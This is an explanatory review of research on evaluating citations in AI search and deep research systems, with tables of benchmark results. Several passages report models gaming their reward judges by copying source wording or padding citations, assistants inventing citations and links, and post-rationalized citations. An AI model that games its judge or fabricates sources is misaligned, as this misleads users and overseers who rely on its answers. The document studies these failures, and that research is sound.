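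A model can also raise its score by padding its answer with citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system that writes and answers peer reviews, penalizes a model for making more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages the model from citing the same few papers repeatedly, but doesn't limit how many papers it cites once each.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model without a support judge. The model reads a passage from a published paper with a citation missing, searches for candidates, and is rewarded for naming the paper that the author cited, so clever wording cannot earn the reward. As with gold lists, the drawback is that another paper that supports the passage equally well counts as wrong.

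### Learning to please the judge

Training can still work when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge passes 90% of supported sentences and 30% of unsupported ones, a model is still rewarded more often for writing supported sentences. Random mistakes slow the training down without changing its direction. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. If the judge passes 95% of the unsupported sentences that reuse the source's words, the model is rewarded more for copying those words than for getting the facts right.

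This may explain why studies of imperfect judges seem to disagree. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to wrong rewards when a judge checks answers against a list of criteria. It measures how well a judge's agreement with a more trusted judge predicts the quality of the trained model, but it doesn't measure which kinds of mistake do harm. Leung and colleagues are more cautious about citations, because judges with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they pass bad citations and reject good ones, and reinforcement learning would reinforce that bias. But they don't think buying the most expensive judge is the solution. When judging whether a source was relevant to a claim, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.91, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.70 at about 14 times the price.

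*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to detect a model that has learned to raise its judge's score without giving better answers. The experiment trains the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, changing only the judge that supplies the rewards. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scores the same answers, and a criterion counts as met only if all three agree. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the answers have improved only by the training judge's standard. The panel is stricter from the start because it must be unanimous, so the sign of reward hacking is a gap between the two scores that widens during training. Leung and colleagues cite research in which training with weak judges produced gains that did not carry over to a stronger panel.

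Some evidence suggests that training models to be assistants makes them invent more citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. Some had only their initial training on text, and others also had the later training that turns them into assistants. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before the later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the assistants invent many more, but not the original models, and the effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

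Naboulsi also built a simple evaluator that judged only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A judge that didn't check citations would therefore have rewarded inventing them. But the assistants may have just been following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi had also registered a prediction that the later training would raise invention most where an honest answer was hardest to give, and it did not. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward caused the invention is "possibly, but not proven". These models were also given no sources, whereas in evidence-based question answering a program can immediately catch an invented name. Finding out whether the reward is to blame would require training the same model with different citation rewards and counting the false citations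 each produces.

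## What the two measures show about current search and research systems

Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences. The figure was 68.7% for perplexity.ai, 67.6% for NeevaAI and 58.7% for Bing Chat, but YouChat's 11.1% pulled the average down. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, at 89.5%, so its citations usually supported the sentences they were attached to, but many of its sentences lacked full support.

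### What changes on the open web

AI search engines choose their own sources, and so do deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. Nobody has labelled the pages these systems choose as relevant or irrelevant, so researchers can't compute source quality. Instead, some researchers use a judge model to check whether each cited page is on the right topic.

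Even with labels, a mark of 1 or 0 for a whole report would not be very informative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave an average of 113 links per question in 2025. If each link independently had a 99% chance of being relevant, only about 32% of reports with that many links would have no irrelevant ones and get a 1 ($0.99^{113}$).

Attributability carries over more easily, because a judge needs only the sentence and the cited page. But the page may have changed or disappeared since the system read it, or it may block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by judging each sentence against the copy of the page that the system retrieved. They could do this because they studied open-source systems, which let them record everything the systems read. Outsiders who test a commercial product usually have to open the links again.

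### Links that lead nowhere

On the web, a program can't catch an invented source by checking a list of names. It has to try the link, and a link that fails may once have worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page from any date. The answers they checked were responses to the 100 research tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). These are some of their results:

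| System | Links checked | Dead | Of all links, counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Across the ten systems, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models that only search (10.7% against 4.8%). However, they tested just two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than most of the search models.

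Four OpenAI search models together had roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A model that copies links from search results should occasionally copy an outdated one, so these models probably wrote some addresses from parametric knowledge. By contrast, about two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once been real pages.

Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which is doubtful because the true shares could be lower or higher. The archive is incomplete, so some links they counted as invented may have led to real pages. They also counted timeouts as dead links, and some of those slow pages were probably still there.

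In a second test, which used questions written by specialists, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare, where readers may most need the source.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program that tests links and let them replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. The share of links known to be dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, but when the researchers opened some of these in a real browser, most were live or merely blocked. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

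### Pages on the right topic that don't support the claim

A working link is only the first requirement. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2026, using research questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online. Each model searched the web and wrote a report. For every pair of a claim and a cited page, a program checked whether the link worked, and a judge model then decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table gives results for nine of the models:

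| Model | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all eleven frontier models, over 80% of the cited pages were on topic and at least 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of the claims passed the factual check. GPT-5.4 ranked second for topic but ninth on the factual check. A reader who opens a few links and finds pages on the right topic would learn very little about whether those pages support the report.

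The topic check is similar to source quality, but it compares each page with the claim that cites it rather than with the question. It also scores each citation separately, so one bad citation doesn't make the whole report fail.

The factual check is close to attributability. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the judge uncertain. Unlike attributability, the check leaves out claims without a citation. It also passes claims that are "consistent" with the page, which is a weaker requirement than entailment.

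The scores could be too low for two reasons. The topic judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't give a limit for the factual check, but if the same one applied, any claim whose evidence came later in the page would have failed. The rule that a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it may have lowered scores too, since the citation may not have been meant for all of them.

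There is little evidence that the judge is accurate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reading 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Judges can be far too strict with web pages. The eight models that Leung and colleagues tested as citation judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the cited pages supported.

If the judge rejected 20% of supported claims and passed 5% of unsupported ones, GPT-5.4's measured 47.7% would correspond to a true share of about 57%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 76.8% to about 96%. Both measured figures would be much too low, but the true gap between the models would be even larger than the measured one. The judge can't have been much stricter than this with Opus 4.5, because a judge that rejected 30% of supported claims could hardly have passed 76.8% of all the model's claims.

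The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. The shares of questions on which models produced a report with valid citations, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of 1/30. That fits 30 questions per model but not 130. If so, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, and the open model Pixtral Large, with a success rate of 16.7%, produced only five usable reports.

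### Support falls as the system searches more

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, where each call is one use of an outside tool such as a web search. These are the shares of claims that passed the factual check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
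| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of the cited pages were on topic for both models. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model is more likely to cite the wrong page for a fact when it has read more pages.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A model limited to two searches will probably write a short report with a few general claims. With 150 calls it can include many specific figures, and specific claims are harder to support however well the model keeps track of its sources. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fixing the claims in advance and varying only the number of other pages the model has read.

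The figures at both ends of the table also need careful reading, because most of GPT-5.4's decline happened between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with fairly little change in between. The paper gives no counts for these figures, and those for two calls could be based on very few claims (11 out of 14 would give 78.6%). The results also don't fully match the main test, in which 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's cited pages were on topic, lower than at any point in this experiment. Claude's steady decline is probably better evidence for the general trend than GPT-5.4's drop to 17%.

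### Why other benchmarks give different figures

*DeepResearch Bench* gives much more favourable results. Du and colleagues collected reports in April and May 2025 and measured citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the linked page supports. Perplexity Deep Research scored 90.2%, Grok Deeper Search 83.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research 81.4% and OpenAI Deep Research 78.0%.

Among the models that only search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94.0%, while four versions of Perplexity's Sonar ranged from 39.4% to 78.7%. Other papers sometimes quote a range of 78% to 94%, which leaves out the weakest systems. A task counts as 0 if the system produces no cited statements, so a low average can also come from missing citations.

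These older systems did not necessarily cite better than the 2026 models. Du and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract each statement with its link, merge statements that gave the same fact from the same page, and compare the rest with the page's text. Onweller and colleagues extend each citation backwards, so their count is more likely to include sentences without their own link. Du and colleagues' judge was also better tested. On 100 pairs, it agreed with people on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones.

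The choice of measure alone can produce a gap of this size. Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation precision of 87.6% and a citation recall of 64.5% for Nvidia's research system AI-Q on the 50 English tasks of *DeepResearch Bench*. The precision is similar to the figures of Du and colleagues, and the recall is similar to those of Onweller and colleagues, although both were computed on the same AI-Q reports.

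The software around a model also matters. In *DREAM* (2026), the open-source agent Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 4.78 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely tied its claims to particular sources. The same model passed the factual check 54.2% of the time in the test by Onweller and colleagues, where the prompt required citations in a fixed format.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, measures something different. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests from Perplexity's users. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, and about five of these concern citations, mostly whether the report cites particular primary documents. A judge model decides which criteria the report meets. The paper doesn't describe anyone opening the cited pages. A report could therefore lose marks for citing an accurate news article instead of the official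 document behind it, or gain marks for citing the right document in support of a wrong figure.

This makes *DRACO*'s citation score more like a comparison with a gold list than like attributability. With criteria weighted by importance, the scores were:

| System | Citation quality |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.5% |
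| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 45.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 42.1% |

Without the weights, the same reports scored between 55% and 76%. The scores also depend on the judge. The leading system's overall score, which also covers accuracy and presentation, was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order. Perplexity's product ranked first on Perplexity's own benchmark, which calls for some caution, although the team had sent back any task on which that product scored above 90%.

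Claude Opus 4.5 with search came last here, but it had the best factual support of the 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested. The two tests used different questions and tools, and their results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can accurately report the pages it finds and still miss the documents an expert would want. *DRBench Pro* (2026) points out that comparisons between benchmarks have to account for differences in settings, model versions and score definitions.

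### Where the errors enter

Developers can't tell from any of these figures what to repair. A deep research system usually consists of several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher retrieves pages and condenses them, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report. A fact or its citation can get lost whenever one agent passes its work to another.

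To find where that happens, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's sentences only with what that agent received. They distinguish four types of error:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the agent relied on material that had no citation when it arrived.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it. One researcher's note cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders for a statement about keeping major holdings, and the main agent repeated the statement without the citation.
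- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all. One note said that the accounting firm PwC would invest \$1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supported the amount, but the percentage came from other documents that the note didn't cite.

GPT-5 mini sorts the sentences into these types, and its labels matched people's on about three quarters of a small sample. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 tasks, with up to 10 sentences per agent and task. The table gives the share of sentences with an error:

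| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 30.9% (GPT-5.2) | 16.8% (GPT-5) | 92.5% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | – | 61.6% (GPT-5 mini) | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% (Nemotron Nano 30B) | 46.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 50.0% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% (Tavily search service) | 0.9% (GPT-5 nano) | 14.9% (gpt-oss-20b) |

The searchers of MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time and make few errors. AI-Q's searcher combines all the pages it found for a query, and its error rate is far higher. Even a very small model, GPT-5 nano, can apparently summarize one page faithfully, while combining several pages and citing them correctly is much harder. However, the searchers also use different models, so the task may not explain all of the difference in error rates.

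In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open, so Hirsch and colleagues disregarded those citations. TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious because 95% of them were hallucinations. Its main agent often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

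Hirsch and colleagues then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back to the agent that introduced the error. In AI-Q, the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors and the researcher 14.8%, although the researcher makes errors more than twice as often. The main agent writes the final report, and its own error rate of 31% is enough to account for most of the 41% of sentences that failed. Many of the researcher's faulty sentences presumably never reached the report.

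The tracing method also attributes more errors to the main agent because it starts from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the main agent then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the main agent. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors in which the main agent had some part than as the share that a perfect main agent would prevent.

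About 30% of the main agent's errors in AI-Q were hallucinations, and the other 70% concerned citations. Citation errors are less harmful, because the system had found support for the statement but failed to pass it on. A plain attributability score would count both kinds of error as unsupported.

Errors made by earlier agents can be particularly hard to notice. In one case, AI-Q's searcher summarized articles about a new office of the US Space Force and added that the office would share its tracking data with civilian users, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated this claim and attached links to the articles. The main agent then restated it in vaguer terms and kept the links. Both later agents were faithful to what they had received, but the reader got an invented claim with citations to real articles on the right subject.

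### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to try two changes to AI-Q, each on its own. One replaced the researcher's notes with short extracts from the pages they cited, because only 3.8% of such extracts had errors. The other added a sentence to the main agent's instructions that told it not to use information without a citation. They tested both on all 50 English tasks:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
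|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about five points without making the reports noticeably worse. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five could be due to chance. Because all versions answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one.

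The mix of remaining errors is better evidence that the instruction worked. Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the main agent's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, because a larger share of the errors now came from attaching an incomplete set of citations or relying on uncited material.

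## What a high score leaves untested

An answer with full marks in source quality and attributability cites only relevant sources, and each source supports the sentence that cites it. The answer can still be false, because its sources may be wrong, and it can be accurate but useless to the person who asked. The model may also have written the answer from what it learned in training and chosen matching citations afterwards, and the reader may never look at those citations.

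### Faithful to a wrong page

In the tennis example from Schimanski and colleagues, the source lists Iga Świątek as the top-ranked woman, and GPT-4 named her and cited the source correctly. Aryna Sabalenka overtook her in October 2024. Given the same source the next week, a model that repeated GPT-4's answer would still have got full marks, while one that named Sabalenka would have got 0 for attributability.

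This does little harm where someone has already chosen the documents, as in the tools for company and climate reports. It matters more on the open web, where a system may cite any page it finds.

A useful warning can lower an answer's attributability score. Abbas and colleagues planted false dates in retrieved passages. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 gave both the false date and the true one, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Smaller versions almost never did this. No source supports such a warning, so a sentence containing it would count as unsupported, although most readers would want to see it.

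In *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 specialists evaluated answers from six systems. For each claim, they judged separately whether the cited evidence supported it and whether the evidence came from a website they considered reliable.

In medicine, about 51% of claims cited a source that the specialist did not rate as reliable, including sources rated "somewhat reliable". About 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims were not fully supported. Systems that searched Google found more reliable pages than those that searched Sphere, a fixed collection of web text. For a question about breast cancer, Sphere supplied a blog comment as evidence. A sentence that accurately reported this comment would be fully attributable.

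The systems in that study date from 2023, so we can infer little about current products from the percentages. But the ratings show that people can judge whether a source is reliable separately from whether it supports a claim. The dataset is public, so researchers could also count the claims that are fully supported by an unreliable page, all of which would meet the standard for attributability.

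In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A program for detecting AI-generated text classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. The program may have misclassified some pages, and an AI-generated page may be accurate. But such a page may contain only another model's parametric knowledge, and an answer it supports would still count as attributable.

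Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries. Google's AI answers linked to significantly fewer sites with high credibility ratings than ordinary search results did, and to significantly more with low ratings. The evidence in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is somewhat more favourable. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results, while Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% and 17% respectively. The two findings are compatible because government sites are a small share of the total.

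The sources a model cites also depend on the question, and few everyday questions have as obvious a source as the statements tested in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). GPT models with web search mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government sites. However, the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already published an article on each statement, and 44% to 59% of the responses linked to that article.

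### Supported but unhelpful

A model could answer the question about autumn leaves with one sentence: "In birches, the yellow comes from carotenoids, which also colour carrots (Lindgren, 2018, p. 40)." This answer would get full marks on both measures, but it doesn't explain why the leaves change colour in autumn.

Schimanski and colleagues left helpfulness unscored partly because they see it as hard to separate from faithfulness. They argue that an answer can be very helpful only if it follows the prompt, including the rules on citations. This comes close to making the two inseparable by definition, because an answer that breaks those rules is then both unfaithful and automatically less helpful.

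Examples from Schimanski and colleagues suggest that an answer's helpfulness can be separated from the quality of its citations. Asked about the top-ranked tennis player, GPT-4 gave only the name, while Zephyr added that the previous number one, Ashleigh Barty, had retired early in 2022. Schimanski and colleagues say it depends whether this extra context makes Zephyr's answer more helpful. It depends on what the user wants, but not on the citations. Researchers could give both answers correct citations, so that they differ only in the sentence about Barty, and ask people which they prefer.

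The example about natural selection and genetic drift is harder because none of the sources was relevant. Llama could offer an explanation only by breaking the rules, so helpfulness and faithfulness conflict. But two faithful refusals can differ in helpfulness. "The sources do not answer this question" is less useful than "The sources cover only the pruning of apple trees", which tells the user what kind of document to look for. Comparing only answers with full marks would therefore avoid most of the difficulty. Schimanski and colleagues similarly suggest that future work look for aspects of helpfulness that are independent of their two scores.

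The specialists recruited by Malaviya and colleagues rated usefulness separately, and their ratings did not follow citation quality. They found 87% to 89% of answers useful when GPT-4 wrote without searching first, compared with 73% to 80% for systems that searched first. Yet when GPT-4 had to supply web addresses from what it had learned in training, the pages usually had nothing to do with the claims. These percentages also exclude refusals. The two systems that searched first and then had GPT-4 answer declined 23% and 38% of questions, so counting refusals as unhelpful would widen the gap.

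If no one measures helpfulness, training on the two scores could reduce it unnoticed. Llama and Zephyr wrote about 10% to 23% fewer sentences per answer on all four test sets when trained on the filtered data instead of the unfiltered data. On the search-engine questions, for example, Llama's average fell from 2.76 sentences to 2.13. The models were prompted to answer concisely, so this may be an improvement. Schimanski and colleagues also note that anyone who prefers longer answers can generate and select longer training examples. But neither score measures whether the missing sentences contained anything the user needed.

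*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) scores answers and citations separately. The benchmark has 6,211 questions, each about a single scientific paper, and eight models were tested on 100 of the questions. The models had to quote passages from the paper, and a program checked whether each quotation appeared there and whether the model had cited every section needed for the answer. A Gemini model compared each answer with an expected answer and rated its accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5.

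| Model | Completeness (1 to 5) | Quotations found in the paper | Needed sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.98 | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.94 | 81.7% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.94 | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 4.88 | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.87 | 83.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.73 | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.66 | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.57 | 70.0% | 63.6% |

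Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most complete answers but ranked sixth for quotations. Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted most reliably and had the second-lowest score for completeness. A single score for citations would have hidden this, although differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions.

The answer ratings are all close to the maximum, so they are less informative than the citation scores. They may also favour Gemini, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and expected answers, and it got a perfect 5 for accuracy. The quotation check confirms that a passage exists, but not that it supports the claim, so it can't replace the attributability measure.

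### Citations added after the fact

A model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer from parametric knowledge and then cite a source that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The answer looks the same as if the model had relied on the source.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. The paper calls it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a source that fits.

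Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite sources, cites passages for their content. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that had a citation in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage came from the original search but the first answer had not cited it, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

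The experiment measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how often models in normal use answer from parametric knowledge. A model might take a fact from the right passage and then cite the wrong one because it contains the same words. Later papers, including the one by Elganayni and Saleh, therefore read too much into this result when they cite it as evidence that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized.

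In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

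This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer every time without the planted words, and in 79% to 90% of cases with them. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' rates were mostly similar to the original model's, and none was clearly better.

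A test of attributability should reject most of the citations these experiments produce. A plot summary with four stray words at the end doesn't establish who played the Joker in a film, so a careful judge would reject it. But the test can't detect that a model answered from memory if the citation supports the answer.

Abbas and colleagues come closer to measuring remembered answers, because they change the facts in the passages and check whether the answer changes too. Their results depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept to the remembered date in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Even when the model could produce the original value without any passages, it followed the altered passage in 191 of 220 cases. So models usually use their sources, at least for numerical facts like these.

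They also report that an entailment model did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from claims based on the passages. They conclude that checking support can't, in principle, detect remembered claims. This is right for ordinary passages, where the remembered fact and the source agree, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. A good judge should have rejected the remembered claims in the experiment because the altered passages contradicted them, and the small entailment model failed to detect the contradiction.

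Looking inside a model might reveal more than its answers do. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to find which parts changed its tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer.

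However, each of their documents was a single sentence about one fact, and the irrelevant ones were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The model may rely on more than names when several documents mention the same country.

Defenders of the two scores can reasonably reply that Schimanski and colleagues designed them to measure traceability, and that a reader can check a supported sentence whatever process produced it. If Okafor's passage establishes that trees stop replacing their chlorophyll, it doesn't matter to the reader whether the model learned this from Okafor or in training. If the model relies on outdated knowledge where the source has newer facts, the source won't support the sentence, so attributability will fall.

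High scores on both measures don't show that an answer as a whole reflects its sources. Suppose one source finds that coffee raises blood pressure and another finds no lasting effect. A model that learned the first view in training might report only that finding and cite it correctly. Both scores would be perfect, but the user would be misled about what the sources found. To detect this, researchers would have to change the sources and check whether the answer changes too.

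Measuring which sources a model uses can also improve its citations. Elganayni and Saleh removed passages from the prompt and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. A passage's similarity to the question hardly predicted its influence. They then trained their reordering program to put influential passages first. The share of cited sentences supported by their sources rose from 74.8% to 79.8% for Mistral and from 72.8% to 75.5% for Llama.

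### What readers do with citations

Traceability is useful only if someone traces the claims, and most people don't. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summary on just 1% of visits to pages with one. The analysis recorded at most three sources per summary, so it may have missed a few clicks, but not enough to change the result much. Many of these searches were probably quick questions, and people who use a research tool at work may check more often.

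Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated the answers. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but they trusted answers with relevant citations most.

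Participants checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so they probably read the cited pages even less often. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so a quick look was apparently enough to remove the unearned trust. People who checked also gave lower ratings overall, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

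In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer before a program searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant links had no influence on the answers. Participants still trusted these answers more.

Aral and colleagues describe a larger experiment with a similar result: links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented. The effect was stronger for people who had less education or worked outside the technology industry. These people may also find it harder to judge a source once they open it.

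Attributability matters more if readers rarely check citations, because they probably won't notice an unsupported sentence, and its citation will make it more convincing. But the score doesn't measure how easy a citation is to use. The source name in the tennis example, "Online2602022, 2019, p.8", doesn't identify who wrote the page or help a reader judge whether to believe it. Aral and colleagues recommend that search companies link each claim to the exact passage that supports it. To test whether this helps, researchers could give people answers with planted errors and record how many they find, and how quickly, with each kind of citation.
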